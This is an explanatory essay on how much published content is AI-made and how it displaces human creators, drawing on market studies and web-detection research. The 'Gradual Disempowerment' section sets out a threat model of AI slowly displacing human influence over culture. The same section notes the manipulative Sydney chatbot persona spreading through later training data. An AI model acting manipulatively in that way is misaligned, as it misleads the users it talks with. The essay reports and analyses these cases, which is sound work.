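# AI-made content in news, entertainment and search: how far it displaces human work and how it affects public attitudes

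## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Generative AI is software trained on very large collections of human work to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI has become cheap enough for almost anyone to use, and people now publish its output as news articles, songs, videos and books. Search engines also use it to answer questions directly, above the links to the pages that hold the information. Some forecasters, commentators and AI researchers conclude that AI-made content will dominate what people read, watch and find, and will change what they believe.

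That conclusion is really a chain of four claims:

1. AI-made items become a large share of everything that people and companies publish.
2. AI-made items, or answers that an AI writes, become a large share of what people actually see.
3. Human writers, musicians and film-makers lose audience and income, and so produce less.
4. Public attitudes shift as a result.

Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. A company can publish a million machine-written pages that nobody opens. A chatbot can draw readers away from newspapers even if people wrote every article on the web. Session musicians can lose their livelihoods to AI songs that don't change anyone's opinions, and a few persuasive AI-written messages might change opinions while human output stays the same. In public discussion, people tend to treat the four as one, usually by citing a figure for supply as if it proved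 the rest.

### Terms

*AI-made content* is text, sound, images or video that a generative model produced wholly or mainly, such as a match report that a model wrote from the score sheet and nobody rewrote. *AI-assisted content* is human work that a model partly drafted or substantially edited, such as a reporter's interview that a chatbot shortened and polished. The boundary is blurred, and researchers in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) doubted that anyone could separate the two cleanly. Many measurements do not distinguish between them. For example, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited, which includes both kinds.

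*Supply share* is the fraction of items published or uploaded that are AI-made. If a music service receives 1,000 songs in a day and 400 of them are AI-made, the supply share is 40%. *Exposure share* is the fraction of what people read, hear or watch that is AI-made. If listeners play those 1,000 songs 10,000 times in total, and 200 of those plays are of AI-made songs, the exposure share is 2%.

The *relative exposure weight* links supply share to exposure share. It is the attention that an average AI-made item gets compared with an average human-made one. In the example, each AI-made song gets half a play and each human-made song gets about sixteen, so the weight is roughly 0.03. With *s* for the supply share and *w* for the weight, the exposure share is *ws* / (*ws* + 1 − *s*). A supply share of 90% and a weight of 0.01 give an exposure share of about 8%. Most people could therefore still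 read mostly human work on a web written almost entirely by machines, if something steered their attention toward it.

The remaining two terms concern human output. *Dilution* means that the human share of supply falls because AI-made items are added. For example, if a site that publishes 100 human-written articles a month adds 300 AI-made ones, the human share drops to a quarter, although the writers produce as much as before. *Displacement* means that human output itself falls because AI-made items or AI answers take its audience or income. This would happen if the same site lost readers to chatbots, laid off most of its writers and published only 20 human-written articles a month. The human share can fall in both cases, so measuring that share is not enough to distinguish them.

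### Models, feeds and results pages

A text model works on one small piece of text at a time. During training, a program runs the model over billions of passages and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts each next piece well. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the model learned by predicting human writing, its output resembles that writing, including its habits. Bestvater and colleagues give the example of the em dash, which journalists and academics use a lot and models use more than people typically do. Many image and video models instead start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture that fits the request remains. Training is expensive, but producing one more article or picture costs very little.

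Making an item does not guarantee that anyone will see it. On apps such as TikTok or Instagram, people mostly see a feed, a list of posts or videos with no natural end. Because there are far more items than any user could get through, software called a ranking algorithm decides which ones to show and in what order. It collects a set of candidates, estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or share each one, and puts the most promising at the top, so an item with low estimates may reach nobody.

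A search engine copies web pages and keeps an index of them. When someone types a query, it finds matching pages and ranks them by relevance and signs of quality, such as links from other sites. Google now often places an AI Overview, a summary written by a model, above the results. Some readers stop at the summary. A search in which the user opens no result is called a *zero-click search*. AI can therefore also affect what people see when humans wrote all the pages in the results.

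### The dead internet theory

Before ChatGPT was released, some people already suspected that machines had taken over the web. In 2021 a user called IlluminatiPirate posted a long thread on Agora Road, a small forum, arguing that bots and automated content had crowded out most human activity online. The user also accused the US government of using the bots to manipulate the population. Tiffany (2021), in *The 'Dead-Internet Theory' Is Wrong but Feels True*, brought the idea to readers of The Atlantic. The article opens with Twitter accounts that posted near-identical lines beginning "i hate texting" and collected between 16,000 and 48,000 likes each.

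Most people who use the phrase today mean only the observation, without the conspiracy. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he had never taken the theory very seriously, but that a lot of Twitter accounts now seemed to be run by language models. A month later Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, said on a podcast that much of the internet was "now just dead". These are impressions from well-placed people, neither of whom gave a count.

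When supporters of the theory do cite numbers, the numbers often measure something other than the supply share. A popular example is a 2016 finding by the security firm Imperva that automated programs accounted for 52% of visits to a large sample of websites. Visiting a page adds nothing to its content, so bot traffic can rise without any change in the supply share.

### The 90% forecast

The best-known number in the debate appears in *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency. The report states that experts expect as much as 90% of online content to be synthetic by 2026. Europol defines synthetic media as anything that AI has generated or manipulated, so AI-assisted work counts too. The report gives no data for the forecast and cites only one source, Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, without a page number.

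Schick, a writer and consultant on synthetic media, explained where the figure came from a year before Europol used it. In a podcast interview, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she credited it to "some experts who I was talking to", without naming them or describing a method, and called it a "punchy stat". Her forecast also differed from Europol's because it covered only audiovisual content and ran to the end of the decade. In an undated article for the accountancy body ICAEW, Schick gave another version, again from unnamed experts: 90% of online video within five to seven years, which she said might be "an ambitious estimate". Counting from the book's publication, that window runs from 2025 to 2027, which may be where Europol's date comes from, but it is less clear how a forecast about video became one about all online content.

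Some of the people who made such forecasts also had related commercial interests. The website of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, lists Schick as an adviser to Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, and to Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating media. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalls making an even bolder forecast around 2020, that AI would generate 95% of internet content by 2025. Riparbelli concedes that the current share is hard to measure, but still expects it to come close to 95% within a few years. Nothing shows that Riparbelli was among Schick's experts. But it matters who the forecasters were, because a forecast with no method behind it rests only on their judgement.

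Even so, the number kept circulating, and Axios repeated it as a Europol estimate in October 2025. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language pages they sampled in July 2026, and on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release.

### The 57% figure

The other popular number comes from real data that journalists misread. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examines how years of free machine translation have affected the web. It uses an existing dataset of matched translations, drawn from Common Crawl, a long-running project that copies web pages. The study merged these matches into groups, so that English "hello", Spanish "hola" and Portuguese "olá" would form one group of three. Sentences with no match in another language were excluded. The resulting collection had 6.38 billion sentences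 in 90 languages, and 57.1% of them were in groups of three or more languages.

The 57.1% is therefore a share of text that already had a translation, and is weak evidence about the web as a whole. In the crawls used to build the collection, only 9.4% of English sentences had any translation, and the share in groups of three or more cannot be higher than that. The groups also include the originals, so if a person writes a sentence in English and software translates it into five other languages, all six sentences count towards the 57.1%. The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, well before ChatGPT.

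Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* presented the study's share of translated sentences as a share of everything online. It also grouped AI-generated text with translation, as if the study had measured both.

Sentences that appeared online in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic measure of translation quality than sentences that appeared in only two, as one would expect if machines had translated them in bulk. Thompson and colleagues conclude that in languages with little text online, machine translation accounts for a large fraction of that text. Based on a small manual check, they suspect that much of it began as low-quality English articles that publishers translated in bulk to earn advertising money. For some languages, then, machine output made up a large share of online text before generative chatbots existed.

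### The culture argument in "Gradual Disempowerment"

The strongest recent form of the argument, in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), relies on neither a conspiracy nor a headline percentage. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover, as institutions replace them with AI one role at a time. Its section on culture, which covers beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media, borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. Customs that helped the people who held them therefore tended to do well, while customs that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others. The paper acknowledges that this was a poor safeguard and that many harmful ideas flourished, but it still limited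 the harm.

Earlier technologies left culture dependent on people. The printing press changed how ideas travelled and the video camera changed how people recorded them, but people still created the work and made up its audience. On this account, AI is the first technology that could take over every human role in culture, including that of the audience. The paper lists several pressures in that direction. AI output is cheap, and a model can tailor it to one person. Chatbots supply patience and affection, which people often cannot get enough of from each other. Societies have not yet learned to be wary of the new risks, and once much of social life runs through AI, anyone who opts out loses connection with other people.

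Selection would then begin to favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on. The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and all of this went into the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out something similar in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it has persisted partly because of machines. Software that generates and tests huge numbers of variants could also find the ones that exploit human biases faster than societies learn to resist them.

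The paper calls the milder outcome relative disempowerment. AI produces most entertainment and educational material, still for human audiences, while human creators serve niche markets or direct AI systems. Human-oriented culture might even flourish as never before. The paper compares it with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but are marginal within the states around them. In the terms set out earlier, this outcome is compatible with dilution alone. The argument doesn't require human artists to produce any less, so evidence of thriving human output would not refute it. It does require exposure, meaning that people get most of their culture from AI or through it. The paper grants that such a world is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but its concern is that people could no longer steer it. In the extreme version, absolute disempowerment,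 culture circulates mainly among AI systems, and people neither understand it nor benefit from it.

This argument is about incentives, with a few early examples. Kulveit and colleagues describe what may happen if current trends continue, but they do not measure how much culture AI makes today or how much of it people consume. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critically examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and one other scenario, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption common to such accounts. AI models have continued to improve since *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The main objections to the argument concern a separate question, whether people will give more attention to AI-made culture as the models improve.

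### Three counter-arguments

One objection is that people care who made a thing and will avoid AI-made content when they recognise it, so even a large supply would neither gain an audience nor reduce human producers' income. Riparbelli, by contrast, predicts that once the novelty fades, nobody will care how a video was made, except in a few formats such as news and sport.

Another argument is that the companies that run feeds and search engines will rank mass-produced AI content low, refuse to pay for it or remove it. These companies decide what gets seen and what earns money, and they risk losing users if junk fills their products.

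The last relies on labels. A label could be a visible notice, provenance data (a record, attached to a file, of how someone made and edited it) or a watermark (a hidden signal that the model adds to its output for software to detect). People would then know what they are looking at and could discount it or filter it out.

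## Why cheap AI-made content can displace human work

All three counter-arguments are about how much attention AI-made content can attract. Low production costs matter because they reduce how much attention a publisher needs.

### The break-even rule

An item is profitable if it earns more from visits than it cost to make. For example, if a website earns $10 in advertising per thousand visits, an article that costs $200 to write needs 20,000 visits to break even, while one that costs $0.20 to generate needs 20. The $200 figure is realistic, since *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, puts the price of human-written content at hundreds of dollars.

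A publisher that breaks even at 20 visits per article can cover subjects that only a few dozen people will ever look up, and that nobody could afford to pay a writer to cover. It can also generate a thousand articles for the price of one human-written article, and break even if one of them draws 20,000 visits and the other 999 draw none.

Each episode from the podcast company Inception Point AI costs $1 to make and turns a profit if 20 people listen, according to Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025). The $1 excludes overhead, according to a passage reposted in Isegoria's *The company is able to produce each episode for $1 or less* (2025), so the audience needed to profit is larger. Still, 60,000 listens would cover the direct cost of a week's 3,000 episodes, and TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reports 12 million downloads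 for the network to date.

Even an article that costs $0.20 to make loses money if it gets only five visits. Graphite's researchers suspect that the AI-made share of new articles stopped growing in early 2025 because publishers found that AI-made articles did badly in search.

### When attention is fixed

The effect of the extra items on human producers depends on where visits to those items come from. Human producers lose the most if readers open the same number of articles each month, however many are available.

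The formula from the previous section then gives the part of that total that AI-made articles take, with *a* for the exposure share, *s* for the supply share and *w* for the relative exposure weight:

*a* = *sw* / (*sw* + 1 − *s*)

Suppose human-made articles each drew 24,000 visits. At $10 per thousand visits, each article earned $240 and cost $200. Someone then adds an equal number of AI-made articles, so *s* = 0.5.

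| Relative exposure weight | AI exposure share | Visits per human-made article | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12,000 | $120 | −$80 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 20,000 | $200 | $0 |
| 0.02 | 2% | about 23,500 | $235 | $35 |

Dilution is the same in every row because the human share of supply has halved in each. Displacement begins when the income from a work falls below the fixed cost of making it. This cost doesn't depend on the size of the audience, and it includes weeks of writing, studio hire and the wage the maker could have earned in another job. At a weight of 0.02 the writers carry on, at 0.2 they only break even, and at 1 they lose money on every article.

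Because margins are thin, the eventual fall in output can be much larger than the initial fall in audience. When some writers leave, the rest pick up their readers, so writers stop leaving once the remaining articles draw 20,000 visits again. If all the writers have the same costs and the AI-made articles stay, a weight of 1 leaves only a fifth of the original human articles. Hobbyists who write for pleasure and writers with a loyal audience would keep writing longer.

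### An image marketplace that admitted AI

The best test of this reasoning comes from a large website that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists use as illustrations. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-made images if sellers labelled them, but for copyright reasons it kept them out of markets for images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, used the branded markets as a control group. They studied about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists, treating each of 1,841 search keywords, 395 of them branded, as a small market. They compared changes in the markets that allowed AI images with changes in the branded markets over the same months, to rule out the effects of site-wide changes.

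Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the study's latest estimates:

| Change caused by admitting AI | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

(An earlier pair of figures, 78% more images and 39% more sales, still circulates through Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win*. They seem to be raw coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which correspond to rises of about 119% and 48%.)

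This is displacement as well as dilution, since human output fell. Sales of human-made images fell by more than their production did, which suggests that buyers switched to AI-made images and weren't just finding fewer human ones. Human artists lost more than a quarter of their sales even though buyers bought far more images overall. The estimates also allow a rough calculation of the weight, in sales per image instead of attention. If images and sales are both set at 100 before the change, there are 85 human-made images with 72 sales and 151 AI-made images with 110 sales afterwards, so an AI-made image sold about 0.86 times as well as a human-made one. The second decimal place is not reliable, because the estimates average over very different markets.

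Artists respond to expected income as well as current income, and some left before the competition arrived. In the six months between the site's announcement of the policy and its taking effect, human production in the affected markets was already down by about 14%. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* describes a similar response on the Chinese creative site Lofter, where creators cut their activity because of what they took the platform's AI policy to mean for their future there. Fear of replacement was among their main concerns.

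Buyers seem to have gained. Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a program they trained on sales from before the change to predict which images would sell. By that measure, the average new image improved, and so did the average human-made one, probably because weaker artists had left. It is less clear whether variety increased. The 2025 version of the study reported that it did, but in a later summary Goldberg describes AI-made images as heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value.

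The site's pricing affected these results. It charges the same price for every image, so AI-made images could not undercut human ones as they can elsewhere. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examines a Chinese platform for commissioned art after a leaked AI model made anime-style pictures much cheaper to produce than other kinds. Average prices fell by 64%, orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%, and established artists kept most of the market. These figures are hard to reconcile, because slightly more than twice the orders at about a third of the price would reduce revenue. But if revenue did rise, lower prices drew in enough new customers to leave many artists better off.

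AI-made content can take attention as well as money away from human creators. On Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, anyone can view pictures for free, and artists collect bookmarks from viewers and turn some of that attention into paid subscriptions. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines Pixiv after October 2022, when the company behind NovelAI released an image generator suited to anime and manga art. The tool drew good single pictures but could not keep a character consistent from panel to panel. AI-made posts soon reached 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, so comic artists could serve as the control group.

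Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among illustrators who linked to paid work and 9.4% among the rest. The larger drop fits the income mechanism, while the smaller one shows that losing attention also discouraged people who sold nothing. Bookmarks per illustration fell too, and artists cut back most if they drew characters from franchises where AI-made pictures were most common. Few established artists had switched to AI. Newcomers made nearly 90% of the AI-made posts, and those who used AI to illustrate uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

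Pixiv data also provide a more direct estimate of the exposure weight. Among posts up to three months old, AI-made illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month and human-made ones about 75, a ratio of 0.84. This comparison covers only artists who were active before the tool came out, and newcomers' pictures may have received fewer bookmarks. Still, the weight on both sites was far closer to 1 than to 0.02.

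Output on particular platforms can fall without the profession shrinking. Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found that the employment and earnings of American artists were more consistent with an early reshuffling of tasks than with immediate harm.

### A formal model of the competition

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models the market as a contest in which creators divide an audience in proportion to their output, adjusted for quality. If people together produce an amount *S* on some topic, an AI trained on that work produces *αS*^*β*. Here *α* measures how efficiently the AI uses human work, and *β*, between 0 and 1, measures how fast it improves as more of that work becomes available. A creator who produces *x* gets the fraction *x* / (*S* + *αS*^*β*) of the total audience,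 whose size depends on the topic's popularity and may grow with *S*. Each creator's costs typically rise faster than output, and some creators have higher costs than others.

If the AI is a single outside competitor, competition reaches a stable outcome under mild conditions. Humans produce less than they would without the AI, but their output still grows with the size of the audience. If every creator can use the AI for free, those with the highest costs switch to it. More switch as the AI improves or the number of creators grows, and fewer switch as the audience grows. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, only a few very efficient people still make their own work. In the simulations, those few did well because most of their human rivals had switched to the AI.

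So the outcome depends on how capable the AI is, how widely creators' costs differ and whether the audience keeps pace with the number of creators. It also depends on the assumption that the AI's output is a function of *S* and falls to zero if human work does, which protects human creators. *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024) uses similar reasoning to conclude that AI cannot take over completely, because with no human work left, anyone using AI would earn nothing and still have to pay for it. But a trained model keeps what it has learned after people stop producing. The assumption is plausible for news, since an old model has no information about yesterday's council meeting, but much less plausible for stock photographs or background music.

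Other models differ on which human work AI displaces. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) predicts that it displaces work of middling quality. In its model, AI can make anything up to a certain quality at almost no cost, while a person's costs rise with the square of quality. Human work slightly above the AI's limit is expensive to make and barely better, so nobody makes it. This leaves a gap between AI work and the surviving human work, which is well above the limit. By this logic, each improvement in AI moves the gap upwards.

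Chaimanowong (2026) argues in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that creators who use AI with little effort get whatever subject matter the model tends to produce, which differs from what audiences want. AI-made items then crowd some segments and leave niches undersupplied, which gives people an opening. The stock image study partly supports this. Goldberg reports that human artists moved into niches after AI arrived, but that in the 2025 version of the study the smallest markets tipped almost completely to AI. These may be different kinds of niche. An unusual style can support a photographer if enough buyers want it, but sales from a keyword with very few buyers cannot cover the cost of a photo shoot, so the break-even rule predicts that cheap AI images will take over that market.

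### Does demand set the limit?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of misinformation leads people to consume more of it only if it was scarce or if people wanted some and could not find it. False stories were already plentiful, cheap to make and usually free to read, while good journalism is often behind a paywall. Even so, the average internet user sees very few false stories. A small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption, and they seek these stories out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. Because attention is limited, a million more false stories would mostly go unread. The main expense is in reaching people, and generative AI does not make that cheaper.

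This is a good reason to doubt that a large increase in content will make people read more. It does less to protect human producers, because AI-made content can displace their work even if total consumption doesn't grow. If attention is finite, every minute spent on an AI-made item is taken from something else. On this account, habit protects established producers, since most people get their news from the same few popular outlets and unknown sites get little exposure. Habit doesn't protect a photographer in the same way if customers find images by searching for keywords.

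The claim that demand is already met also fits misinformation better than other content. Simon and colleagues point out that someone looking for a false story will accept almost any that supports the right narrative. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car for a piece on petrol prices is harder to satisfy. When AI-made images arrived on the stock site, total sales rose by 82%, which suggests that buyers had wanted pictures they could not find.

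Personalisation extends this reply. If an item costs almost nothing to make, it can be profitable with an audience of one, so a service can make a song or story for a listener whose taste no professional could afford to serve. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform that offers both creators' work and content generated to order. In one case, the platform earns more on the generated content, and sells as much of it as it can without driving away a creator it needs. Simon and colleagues were sceptical of personalisation, partly because 2023 models had no direct information about their users. Some chatbots now remember earlier conversations, which weakens that objection. They also argued that tailored political messages persuade people only slightly better than general ones, but this has little bearing on whether people enjoy a made-to-order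 song. There is little evidence on whether they do. The closest comes from the Chinese commissioning platform, where customers order pictures to their own specification and orders more than doubled as prices fell.

AI can also make searching easier. Reaching people is less of an obstacle when they are already asking a question, as they are when they use a chatbot or see an AI Overview. A reader who gets the answer there has less reason to open the page it came from, so the page's author can lose a visit even if total demand for information stays the same.

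Searching may become harder, though, for someone who wants human work. Zhang and Zhang assume that each additional AI-made item makes everything else slightly harder to find. In their model, consumers and producers together gain from AI if clutter bothers people little, but its further spread leaves them worse off if clutter bothers people a lot. Goldberg and Lam found a hint of this on the stock image site. The human-made images on offer had improved, but the ones customers bought showed no detectable improvement. The researchers attribute this to the influx of images, which made the good human-made ones harder to find.

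## How much of the web's text is AI-made

The stock image site required sellers to label AI-made pictures, but web pages rarely carry such a label, so researchers have to estimate the supply share of text from the words on the page. Estimates from four studies published in 2026 range from 10% to 50%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted, but one threefold gap is harder to explain.

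### How AI detectors work

An AI detector is software that estimates from patterns in a text whether a model wrote it. Some detectors are *trained classifiers*, which developers make by training a language model to tell passages written by people from passages written by models. The detection company Pangram built Open Pangram this way, using human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated examples. Open Pangram gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the score at which it flags a text.

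Other detectors are *predictability tests*, which need no labelled examples. A model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next piece of text, so its output tends to be unsurprising to another model. The test measures the average surprise:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of pieces in the text, *x*ᵢ is one of those pieces, and *P* is the probability the testing model gave that piece based on everything before it. A low *L* suggests that a machine wrote the text. Text on some subjects is surprising no matter who writes it, so a test called Binoculars divides *L* by a baseline that measures how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model given the same text.

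A predictability test can mislabel human writing as AI-made if models have memorised it. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), which used Binoculars to look for websites made up mostly of machine-written prose, wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible. Short AI-made texts are also harder to detect. On one dataset the paper cites, Binoculars missed 4% of AI-made passages of 256 tokens (the pieces of text that models work with) but 20% of those of 128 tokens.

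Classifiers do badly on text unlike their training examples. Visokay, Pan and colleagues found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-made English text on one benchmark but only 36% of AI-made text in other languages. The newest commercial classifiers are much better when either a human or an AI wrote the whole text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the fully human documents and 96.7% of the fully AI-made ones.

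Mixed authorship is much harder to classify. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of human-written abstracts after a model had lightly edited them, while GPTZero, a competing product, flagged 38–49%. But the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-made abstracts after a "humanizer", a tool that disguises AI text, had reworked them. Detectors also disagree on ordinary journalism. In a check of 500 articles for the newspaper audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero judged 108 to be human-written that Pangram had labelled AI.

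The false-alarm rate also depends on the cut-off for counting a text as AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. False alarms were rare when only confident "AI" verdicts counted, but with GPTZero they were about ten times as common when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts counted too.

### Correcting the count

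Two numbers describe a detector's errors. *Sensitivity* (*Se*) is the share of AI-made pages that it flags, and *specificity* (*Sp*) is the share of human-made pages that it correctly passes. If *p* is the true share of AI-made pages, the share that the detector flags, *q*, is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

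*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are AI-made, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 80 of the AI-made pages and 45 of the 900 human-made ones, or 12.5% of all pages. Correcting for the detector's error rates gives the true share of 10%: (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10.

False alarms matter most when AI-made pages are rare. He and Govindan give the example of a web where 5% of sites are mainly machine-written. If a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written sites, about one in six of the sites it flags will be human-written.

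The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Researchers can measure a detector's specificity on pages from before ChatGPT, since nearly every flag on those must be a false alarm. Specificity can be much lower on web pages than in laboratory tests. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates were triggering them.

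A detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-made text it catches, is harder to measure because nobody has a large collection of real web pages known to be AI-made. Researchers have to test detectors on text that they or others generated for the purpose, some of it with models from 2023, and assume that the detectors do about as well on the web.

### Four estimates

All four studies rely on large archives of web pages. Three use Common Crawl. The fourth, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), uses the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s.

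| Study | Sample | Detector | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from crawls between January 2019 and August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars on pages with English | Existing pages with AI-made or AI-edited text, corrected for error | 23.6% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, from crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 | Open Pangram | Existing pages that AI wrote or substantially edited, uncorrected | 10% in July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
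| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages, one per site, in monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram 3 | New sites with AI-made or AI-assisted text, uncorrected | About 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | New articles that are mainly AI-made | 50% in early 2026 |

Visokay and colleagues have by far the largest sample, and only their estimate, of the four, corrects for both the AI pages that detectors miss and the human pages they wrongly flag. They grouped pages by language, length, type of web address and how heavily other sites link to the site. They then used a statistical model to find the AI share in each group that best explained the detectors' flags. They used 30 crawls from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and benchmark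 texts to estimate how often they miss AI text. The model let both rates change once after 2021.

By this estimate, the share of pages with AI-made or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since. The stated margin of error for August 2026 is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it depends on the assumption that specificity changed only once. When the researchers let specificity drift from crawl to crawl in a small trial, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, because an increase in false alarms could then account for many of the new flags. The researchers could not tell from the data which version was right.

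Results from another detector make a large rise in false alarms less likely. Bestvater and colleagues also ran 62,370 of their pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT but showed a similar rise in flagged pages afterwards.

Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector, Binoculars, but it flagged only 8–13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the latest crawls, although it had caught 34–73% of AI-involved text on the benchmarks. The 23.6% figure therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram.

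Graphite tested its detectors on articles similar to those in its study. They flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, under 2% of articles it generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors would change the 50% figure by less than a percentage point. But Graphite did not test the detectors on AI drafts that a person had reworked.

### Why the figures differ

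Bestvater and colleagues put the AI-made share at 10% of all existing pages and 35% of new ones. The first figure is lower because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. If dated pages were typical, the two figures would be consistent with about a quarter of all pages being newer than ChatGPT. But only 10–15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and if those are more often blog posts and news stories, 35% may be too high for new pages in general.

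The result also depends on the type of page counted. Graphite kept only pages that had at least 100 words, a date and a tag identifying them as articles, and that its own classifier labelled as articles or lists. This excludes shops, home pages and forums, and keeps the type of page that publishers can mass-produce to attract search traffic. The result covers only news articles, blog posts and listicles, although Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) presented it as a sign that AI had not overtaken the web.

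Dolezal and colleagues took one page from each site and excluded pages deep within a site, so a site that mass-produces articles counts no more than a small business's home page. They also dated each page by when the Internet Archive first saved it. Some pages must have been years old by then, which would lower the AI share. Both choices help explain why their AI share was 35% in mid-2025, when Graphite's figure for articles was already near 50%.

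Graphite's figure for the AI-made share of new pages has been flat since early 2025, while the AI-made share of existing pages has kept growing. These trends are compatible because, if half of all new pages are AI-made, they raise the overall share until it also reaches half. For example, a web of 100 pages might start with 10 that are AI-made. If 20 pages chosen at random are replaced each year, and half of the replacements are AI-made, there will be 18 AI-made pages after one year and about 24 after two.

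In this example, growth slows from 8 points in the first year to about 6 in the second because more of the disappearing pages are AI-made. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, which a plateau among articles cannot explain by itself. Perhaps AI is still spreading among other types of new page, owners are using it to rewrite their old pages, or new pages are replacing old ones faster than before. None of the four studies tests these explanations.

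The studies also differ in how much AI involvement they require to count text as AI-made. The figures of 24% and 10% include human writing that a model edited, while Graphite counted only pages that were mainly AI-made. This difference hardly mattered in Graphite's sample, where Pangram found AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of articles, but it may matter more on the wider web. In tests on essays and scientific texts co-written by people and AI, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. The low overlap between the two detectors on web pages could therefore mean that many of those pages were AI-assisted, although false alarms by Open Pangram would also produce it.

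He and Govindan offer a check on this with a method designed to ignore human text that a model has polished. They scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and looked at the pattern of scores across the site, which cancels out many errors on single pages. In tests, the method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and about 0.6% of polished ones. Among sites in Common Crawl with enough prose to test, the share that were mostly machine-written rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. He and Govindan consider this a lower bound, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. AI-assisted writing may account for part of the 24%, but sites that are mostly machine-written are also common.

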